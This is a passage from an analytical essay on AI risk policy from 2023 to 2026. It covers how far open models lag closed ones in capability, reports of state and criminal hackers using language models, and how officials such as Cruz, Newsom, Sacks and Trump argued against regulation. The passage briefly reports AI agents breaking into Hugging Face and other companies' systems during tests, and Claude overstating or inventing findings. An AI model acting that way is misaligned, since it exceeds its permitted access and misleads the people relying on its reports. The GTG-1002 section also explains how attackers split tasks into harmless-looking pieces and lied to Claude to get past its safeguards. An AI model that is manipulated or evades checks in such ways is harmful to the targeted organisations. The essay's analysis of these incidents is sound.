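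NTIA had declined to restrict open models because it lacked evidence of harm. The Action Plan promoted them mainly because of competition with China, which was also the reason officials gave. A catastrophe involving Llama in 2024 would have made that promotion much harder to defend, so the absence of one probably helped.

The same concern has shaped policy since. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, but it had not restricted the models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). By then the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,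 were Chinese. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

### Why earlier releases may say little about the next one

Some people argue that future open models could be dangerous even if every release so far has been harmless. If serious danger begins only above a certain level of capability, and open models reach each level some months after closed ones, the open models released so far may not have reached the dangerous level.

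Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous at a score of 155 on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, passed that score in February 2026. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models that spring, scored 151.6 in April. LLaMA, R1 and Kimi K2.6 would then all be below the threshold, and we could infer very little from their harmless releases about the first open model above it.

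Epoch estimated the delay by taking the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months. This test was generous to open models, because one could count as having caught up if it came out ahead in only 5% of repeated calculations with resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the delay grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

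*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British AI Security Institute, compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and it got as far in the 32-step simulation as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Nobody was actively defending the simulated networks, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company.

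In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that the gap was closing. Other estimates show no such trend. Epoch's estimate of the delay in general capability rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

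An average delay is also a poor guide when closed models improve suddenly. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would reach that level between August and November. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that an AISI official, Andrew Strait, warned that something like this could happen soon. But AISI said it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat those jumps. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

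The lag argument depends on the danger starting fairly abruptly. If the danger rose smoothly with capability, better open models should already have caused a growing number of medium-sized disasters, and their absence would be reassuring. Fraud probably does rise smoothly, since a slightly better model can write slightly better scam emails. The danger from biological weapons would start more abruptly, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has no weapon.

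The lag argument can excuse any failed warning, as can the complaint that laboratory trials are always out of date. But because of the delay, researchers can check by switching off the safeguards on a closed model and learning, some months ahead, roughly what an open model will allow.

The laboratory trial of 153 beginners was close to such a check. It found that closed models without safety filters gave little measurable help, though participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's general index eight months after GPT-5's release. If that index is a fair guide to ability in practical biology, which is uncertain, the trial is better evidence about the open models of early 2026 than the absence of an attack is.

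A government relying on compute thresholds would probably miss the first dangerous open model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which outscored the original GPT-4 by 22 points, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's order required companies to report.

### Whether defenders gain from the delay

The lag between closed and open models can also help defenders. If a closed model can find a hole in a hospital's software in April and an open model can find it in October, the hospital has six months to repair it, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Open models can also help with defense. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive,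 Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, thought this overstated the advantage. He said criminals who hold data for ransom can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Closed models have weaknesses too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards on models from xAI and Google, though those companies can repair the faults.

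Fixing a software flaw can help attackers find it. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. These were researchers' tests, but they cast doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

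The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly people can use it. A software company can send out an update within days, although many customers will install it late or never. Vaccines take longer. The first ones for Covid-19 were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record but still longer than the four to six months that Epoch estimates for the general delay.

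## State hackers' use of language models, 2024–2026

Companies that run AI models can see some of what real attackers do with them. A hacker using ChatGPT or Claude has to send each request to the company's computers, so its investigators can connect the request with other suspicious activity and close the account. From February 2024 until early 2025, these investigators reported that hackers working for governments were gaining little from AI. In August 2025, they began to describe break-ins in which AI did much of the hacking.

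Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want customers to believe their models are powerful, and Google and Microsoft sell protection against hackers. Each company has the clearest view of its own systems, so all of them may miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

### The quiet reports of 2024

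On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports on five groups linked to governments, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed their accounts. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming.

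Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) has more detail on each group. Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian military intelligence unit, asked about satellite communications and radar, which may have been useful for the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for foreign experts on North Korea and drafted messages that were probably meant to trick them. The Iranian group wrote deceptive emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. One of the Chinese groups used the models much as other people use a search engine. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

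OpenAI concluded that its models gave hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities". In earlier tests, outside security experts had also found that GPT-4 added little to what people could already do with public non-AI tools. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no particularly new methods.

The five groups were only a sample of the more than 300 that Microsoft was tracking at the time, 160 of which worked for governments. But they included experienced hackers from four countries, and if the AI of 2023 had transformed these hackers' work, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had a fair chance of noticing.

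Google reached a similar conclusion about its chatbot Gemini a year later. Its researchers studied misuse during 2024 and found government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, according to TechTarget, but they found no new techniques. Computer Weekly quoted them as writing that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Google's later summary, *AI risk and resilience*, added that the groups had largely failed to get around Gemini's safeguards.

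Google published these findings in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The public evidence at the time indicated that state hackers had so far gained little from AI. But that evidence was about the models of 2024, and it was out of date within about five months.

### The first signs of change

In June 2025 Anthropic identified an extortion campaign in which an attacker had used Claude to help carry out break-ins, whereas the groups of 2024 had mostly asked models for information and simple code. People still directed the operation closely. Anthropic published the case in August and called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and let AI write it.

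In June 2025, Google's investigators found Russian military intelligence using a program against Ukraine that, while running, obtained the commands it needed to collect documents from a language model. Most malicious software carries its instructions with it. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, described the program as the first of its kind that Google had seen in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency team had also reported on it.

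In early 2024, the unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard was asking OpenAI's models for help with simple scripts, and OpenAI closed the unit's accounts. Sixteen months later, the unit was using Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Closing accounts may have slowed the unit down, but it can't be the whole reason state hackers achieved so little with AI in 2024, because the unit could go elsewhere. More likely, the warnings about AI and hacking were early, and both the models and the hackers' skill in using them improved.

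In the same report, Google declared a "new operational phase of AI abuse", which was a strong conclusion to draw from five programs. It classed two as experimental. One of these was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to hide from antivirus software, but its makers had switched off part of that function and the program couldn't yet break into anything. Google had seen the other three in real operations, though by its description one of them merely contained text intended to fool AI-based security tools. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was more cautious in a separate article, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such software.

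### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published the same month, described a larger operation. The company had detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", which would be about one target in seven if a handful means four or five.

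The hackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person chose a target, and the system divided the operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, each of which received only a harmless-looking piece. The hackers also lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for. People stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, to authorise the use of stolen passwords, and to decide which data to take.

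Anthropic estimated from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical work" and people did the rest. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, several per second. No one can type that fast, so this is good evidence that the hackers had automated much of the operation.

The percentage is less informative than it looks. Anthropic gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest do too, people contributed only 3–5% of the hours, so the share depends on whether one counts time or effort. The estimate also excludes anything the hackers did without Claude, such as any time they spent studying their targets by other means, because Anthropic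 could not see it.

Claude's high share of the work doesn't show that it helped GTG-1002 greatly, because the hackers might have done the same work by hand more slowly. Measuring how much it helped would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the group could have broken into without it. According to Anthropic, the hackers were well funded and professional, and relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools that anyone can download. They may have gained mostly speed and the ability to attack more targets at once, which could still matter a great deal to defenders.

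Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, which weakens the company's own headline claim. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could not verify much of the account because Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other security teams look for the same intruders on their own networks. It did notify the authorities and affected organisations, which could then dispute its account. Anthropic has since softened its description of the culprits. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the November 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. That may be only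 loose wording, but anyone who cites GTG-1002 as a proven act of the Chinese government is claiming more than Anthropic now does.

### The reports of 2026

Later reports made it harder to treat GTG-1002 as an isolated case. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described mostly productivity gains, but by May Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. According to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*, Google had also found that attackers had probably used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The attackers had planned to use it widely, and Google said that discovering the attack "may have prevented that from happening".

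This is stronger evidence of prevention than Meta's count of refused image requests, because Google identified a specific plan and an action that could have stopped it. We still don't know how much damage the attack would have done. It would probably have been publicly recorded as a disaster if it had gone ahead, but few people outside the security industry will remember that it didn't happen.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The main state-linked case involved hackers whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, military bodies and makers of drone parts. They used AI at every stage. When security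 products detected their malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected.

"Targeted" includes organisations that the hackers only planned to attack, but Anthropic also listed actual thefts. The hackers took email from at least eight organisations and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

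The evidence for the Midnight Blizzard case is stronger than for GTG-1002. Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time and that security experts had mostly praised its report. It is still uncertain how much language models helped the group, which was skilled long before it had them.

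Criminals provide better evidence of uplift than state hackers because they started with fewer resources. Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals, and that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted the methods it had described in November 2025. People it linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others in the collective stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and threatened to publish it. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who mass-produced attack code.

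These harms were serious, but none was the kind of national catastrophe that leaders had discussed at Bletchley. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable, and it warned that they weren't typical. Martin points out that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic also had a business interest in some of the material. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company used the same report to accuse Alibaba and other Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities.

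*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an earlier analysis, sorted the activity of hackers Anthropic had caught into standard categories. The company had banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to write malicious software. Only about 58 (7%) had used it to help them move through a network after breaking in, which takes more skill. So most of the hackers Anthropic caught were not running operations like GTG-1002, though one person can hold many accounts and the best hackers may be the least likely to get caught.

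### How autonomous the attacks became

In September 2026 Google's investigators described an attack from the second quarter of the year in which a suspected criminal gave written instructions to a set of AI agents. In less than six hours the agents helped plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. But Google had "not yet observed" anyone using a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). One Chinese espionage group had used Gemini to try to build such a system, but Google had shut down the accounts and equipment involved.

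Ten weeks later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The post also promotes the company's security products. Google published its full report the same day under a more modest title, which described AI-driven attacks as having crossed "a significant threshold".

The most relevant new evidence was a system that found and exploited weaknesses without a person involved. Google's investigators connected it with attacks on French websites, mostly in media, entertainment and education, according to the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. That is a real change from September, but breaking into websites is only part of a spy agency's work, which also includes choosing targets and deciding what to steal. John Hultquist, chief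 analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

### Whether tests or harm reports moved first

Governments can use test scores as a warning if the scores rise before attackers do more damage. If the damage comes first, tests are less useful, and governments lose less by waiting for evidence of harm. The table below lists tests and real use in chronological order. It omits the break-ins that AI agents carried out during tests in 2026, because no hostile government or criminal directed them.

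| When it happened | Test or real use | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Test | Security experts find that GPT-4 adds little to existing tools | By February 2024 |
| 2023 to early 2024 | Real use | Five state-linked groups use models for research, translation and simple code | February 2024 |
| 2024 | Real use | Groups from more than 20 countries use Gemini, with no new techniques | January 2025 |
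| Winter of 2024–25 | Test | AI models make large gains in coding and mathematics | By February 2025 |
| June 2025 | Real use | Anthropic identifies an extortion campaign that used Claude | August 2025 |
| June 2025 | Real use | Russian software used against Ukraine takes commands from a language model | By November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Real use | GTG-1002 targets about 30 organisations | November 2025 |
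| December 2025 to August 2026 | Real use | Russian spies and several criminals run AI-driven campaigns | September 2026 |
| April 2026 | Test | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 bring some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute has seen | By July 2026 |
| April to June 2026 | Real use | AI agents help steal thousands of credentials in under six hours | September 2026 |
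| By October 2026 | Test | The open model GLM-5.3 turns Firefox security fixes into working attacks | October 2026 |
| By November 2026 | Real use | Attackers use AI to turn newly published fixes into attacks | November 2026 |

In 2025, the gains on coding tests that Ó hÉigeartaigh noted after the Paris summit came several months before the first cases in which AI did much of the hacking. Reports of harm also took longer than test results to reach the public. Anthropic took about two months to publish each of its 2025 cases, and Google took up to five. A government that waited for public reports of harm would have learned of AI's larger role in hacking in August 2025 at the earliest, about half a year after the test results.

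A rise in test scores before an attack doesn't by itself show that the two are connected, because scores have risen almost continuously since 2023 and some rise would come before any harm. The early gains were also in general programming, which is related to hacking but is a different skill. Better evidence would be a gain on a test of one particular ability, followed by real attacks that use it.

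Researchers showed that an open model could turn published security fixes into attacks, and within weeks Google reported that attackers were using AI in the same way. The attackers may well have started before the researchers published, in which case the test confirmed an existing danger.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models in the AI Security Institute's tests, which include simulated attacks on undefended networks. Anthropic has found no malicious hacking with Mythos models, and the hackers in its September report used less powerful Anthropic models. The company says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker, so they may have prevented such attacks. If open models reach the same level and attacks still don't get worse, the institute's tests will have overstated the danger.

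### How the British forecast did

In October 2023, British officials forecast that AI would mainly make existing crimes faster and larger. Hultquist's summary three years later is almost the same. The officials deserve credit for saying so when much of the public discussion was about entirely new dangers.

The officials also gave AI a 25–35% chance of fully automating hacking by 2025. As far as anyone has shown, that didn't happen. In GTG-1002, the most automated campaign Anthropic had seen by then, people still approved the important steps and had to check the model's claims. A 30% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.09, much worse than the 0.0025 for a 5% forecast.

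That scoring does not measure how close the outcome was. Before the end of 2025, hackers had used an AI system to do most of the hands-on work of a spying campaign, and less than a year later Google found a system that broke into websites without human help. Someone who gave full automation only a 5% chance would have scored better but might have been less prepared for 2026.

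## How officials used the absence of disasters, 2023–2026

By early 2025, officials who thought the warnings about AI were exaggerated could point out that AI had caused fairly little harm involving elections, biological weapons or hacking. If this persuaded governments to worry less, we might expect officials to mention it when they explained their decisions.

Some arguments sound as if they rely on the absence of disasters but don't. Suppose three neighbours vote against fitting sprinklers in their block of flats. Dora says an inspector expected a fire by last winter and there wasn't one. Emil says a fire is purely hypothetical. Farah would rather repair the lift. Only Dora's argument depends on there having been no fire. Emil could have made his before the winter began, and Farah might vote the same way even if she expected a fire.

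### Dangers that were "all theoretical"

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued for years that the most serious dangers of AI were hypothetical. In a statement to a 2023 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Sen. Cruz*, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and urged Congress to "pause before we regulate". He wrote that people had also panicked about cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and that such panics had "generally not borne out".

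Cruz could not yet say that the predicted AI disasters had failed to arrive, because the 2024 elections were still to come and Amodei's forecast about biological weapons would not fall due until July 2025 at the earliest. He pointed instead to the absence of disasters from other technologies, including cars. Cars fit his argument poorly, because governments did regulate them, with driving licences, speed limits and safety standards. His other reasons would have applied even if the dangers of AI were real. He credited light regulation with the success of American internet companies, and he feared that new rules would let China get ahead.

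In July 2024, at a hearing on AI and privacy, Senator Ted Cruz accused the Biden administration of relying on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Later that month, when the committee met to vote on several AI bills, he called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and added that "we've never actually seen such damage from AI", according to remarks the committee published. Among prominent statements by officials in these years, this one most plainly cites the absence of harm.

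Cruz was talking about existential dangers, though, and the fact that he had never seen such a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was low. If AI had wiped out humanity, no senator would have been alive to report it, so he could truthfully have said the same thing however great the danger was. Whether smaller disasters had occurred would have been better evidence for the committee. But the American election was still more than three months away, and the public trials on biological weapons had tested only the models of 2023.

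Cruz spent much more of the speech on *regulatory capture*, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He claimed that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded those that would burden smaller competitors. A company could do all this whether or not its products were dangerous.

He did support regulation where he could see victims. With Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, he had introduced the Take It Down Act, which would make websites remove fake sexual images of real people, and he called it "a tailored solution to a real problem". A visible AI disaster might also have led him to support regulation, which is some reason to think the lack of one mattered.

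But Cruz could also oppose regulation while accepting that the risk might be large. In 2025 he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over the world, and Musk put the chance at 20%, or maybe 10%, within ten years. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", according to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. He was joking, but Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who also runs an AI safety campaign group, described Cruz's real position in similar terms, saying he thought the United States had to beat China whatever the risk.

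Some Europeans also treated the worst dangers as imaginary. In his RUSI commentary on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that speakers told delegates, from the opening address onwards, that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. People can dismiss a risk this way without waiting for a prediction to fail.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing a law to prevent AI catastrophes. SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon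 Valley* (2024). Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill.

Wiener expected opponents to say that the harms had not happened. He thought governments had a habit of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He told KQED, in response to the charge that the dangers were hypothetical, that people were already trying to cause the harms covered by the bill, such as shutting down an electric grid. The question for him was whether AI would make this easier.

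When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). These statements don't support treating the veto, as people sometimes do, as a sign that politicians had stopped worrying.

Newsom objected to the bill's criteria for covering models. It applied to models that were expensive and took a great deal of computation to train, but a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. For example, a model trained only on the genetics of viruses could be exempt while a large one that mostly helped people write emails was covered. Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

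He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Elsewhere in the message he asked for analysis of how the capabilities of AI systems were changing, which a government can collect without waiting for a disaster. Test results showing that a model could help a beginner make a weapon would seem to meet his standard, even if nobody had used the model to make one.

The absence of disasters may still have influenced Newsom. In his veto message, he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and he listed deepfakes among the current risks that legislators had tackled. It is easier to show that a risk is known when someone has already been hurt. Supporters of SB 1047 had to rely on tests and arguments, and in September 2024 the published tests of whether AI could help with biological weapons were still fairly reassuring.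 If hackers had used AI to black out a city that summer, Newsom could have made the same objections to the bill, but vetoing it without offering a replacement would have been much harder.

Newsom also had an economic reason for caution, noting near the top of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity and said he wanted safeguards in place while the state could still "act before a catastrophe occurs", according to a California State Senate press release.

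Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026, when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators of AI and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These laws fit his earlier request for better evidence, but they also followed a summer of serious incidents, so we can't tell from the timing whether he was carrying out an old plan or responding to new events.

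### The prediction that Sacks said had failed

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, made the clearest claim that a prediction about AI had failed. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in full under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks was writing about a *rapid take-off*, in which the leading AI system improves itself so quickly that it leaves every competitor behind and becomes far more intelligent than people. He saw instead that the leading models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He did not mention election deepfakes, biological weapons or hacking. Axios also took his main point to be that one model was now unlikely to dominate the rest.

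The only familiar near-term harm he discussed was mass unemployment, which he called overhyped. That claim was in dispute. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs that July, with nearly half connected to AI and other "technological updates", though one month of layoffs doesn't settle much either way.

The close competition Sacks pointed to was good evidence against anyone who expected a take-off to be under way by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence against people who expected one later. People who predict a rapid take-off generally expect it to begin once AI can do most of the work of AI research, which happens in 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then, they could expect close competition just as Sacks did.

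Sacks conceded that the situation "could change", but over the following year it changed less than some of his critics might have expected. Although AI models improved a great deal, no company gained a large lead over the others.

Sacks's post came too late to explain the main change in American policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order almost seven months earlier and published his AI Action Plan in July, so the evidence Sacks cited from GPT-5 and its competitors can't have influenced either decision. Sacks may have believed all along that the doomers were wrong, and that belief may have influenced the plan.

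Within six months he was using a different argument, which did not depend on whether the doomers had been right. At Davos in January 2026, he worried that the United States could lose the AI race because of a "fit of pessimism" and as many as 1,200 state AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

### China, growth and state laws

JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 is probably the best-known statement of the new American policy. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*), and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought leaders at technology conferences were usually too "risk averse", and he wanted to keep the United States ahead, avoid excessive regulation, protect AI from ideological bias and create jobs.

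At the Paris AI Summit, Vance didn't claim that the predictions of 2023 had failed. He thought the benefits of AI mattered more than its dangers, a view someone could hold even after a disaster. He said his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Like Cruz, he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. He ended by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, a programmer's edited copy of the speech).

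Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted the summit's closing statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If the report is right, the administration probably did this because it disliked all three subjects for broader political reasons, not because of new evidence about existential risk. Such evidence would have given it no reason to remove the United Nations as well.

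British ministers gave more priority to growth without calling the warnings false. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". EU leaders in Paris emphasised investment, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for European AI. They could promise this money without taking a view on whether past predictions about AI were right.

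Trump gave his fullest official explanation for opposing AI laws on 11 December 2025, when he signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and make the states that had them ineligible for certain federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws.

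His reasons were competition with foreign adversaries, the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules, and the tendency of some states to regulate beyond their borders. He also objected to ideological bias, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he thought might force AI models to give false answers. He did not argue that AI had turned out to be safer than people feared. He wrote that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which is a reason not to take much comfort from the first few years.

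Trump exempted child safety laws from the override he asked his advisers to draft. AI had already harmed children, most visibly through fake sexual images, so this may be another case of politicians accepting regulation because there were real victims. But laws to protect children are popular anyway, and he also exempted state rules on data centres and on the government's own use of AI.

### Trump's response when harm did arrive

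By September 2026, AI had caused serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. If Trump's opposition to regulation had depended on the absence of harm, we might have expected him to reconsider.

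On 13 September, Trump told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. He also claimed on social media that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

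Trump's phrase "things that won't happen" was a prediction, not an observation that something had failed to happen, and he made it after the most alarming incidents so far. It therefore doesn't show that the quiet years had persuaded him. His other argument, about winning the race with China, dates back at least to Cruz's statement of 2023. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also used it, saying he wanted "some guardrails" but warning that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China".

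Sacks conceded more than Trump did. A year after announcing that the doomers were wrong, he was willing to consider that the danger might be real. He wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he still opposed the regulation they were asking for. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suspected them of wanting to avoid lawsuits and lock in their lead.

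The administration's actions changed more than Trump's speeches did. In June 2026 he signed an executive order calling for a framework of safety standards for new models. In July officials were discussing voluntary standards with AI companies and considering an independent body to vet models, according to Lau and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, but in the same post he announced an "AI Force" that would be "looking for BAD", according to AFP's *Trump says he will create 'AI Force'* (2026). Ten days later he praised the "tremendous self-policing" of executives who had just signed a voluntary safety accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026).

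An administration can evidently respond to events without its president admitting that they changed anything. Officials in 2025 may likewise have relaxed partly because nothing terrible had happened, while giving China and economic growth as their reasons.

### Whether the quiet record changed anyone's mind

The table sorts the main American statements by the argument each official used.

| Date | Official | Main argument against new rules | Does it depend on harms not having happened? |
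|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cruz | Earlier panics about technology came to little; rules would help China | No, he cited other technologies |
| July 2024 | Cruz | The gravest dangers are theoretical; large companies want rules that protect them | Partly |
| September 2024 | Newsom | SB 1047 selects models by size and lacks enough evidence | No, though he preferred to regulate known risks |
| February 2025 | Vance | Growth and American leadership matter more; rules protect big companies | No |
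| August 2025 | Sacks | No AI system has raced ahead of the others | Yes, but the missing event was a rapid take-off |
| December 2025 | Trump | State laws are a burden in a race with adversaries | No |
| January 2026 | Sacks | Pessimism and state laws could lose the race | No |
| September 2026 | Trump | The feared events won't happen; the United States must beat China | No, this is a prediction |

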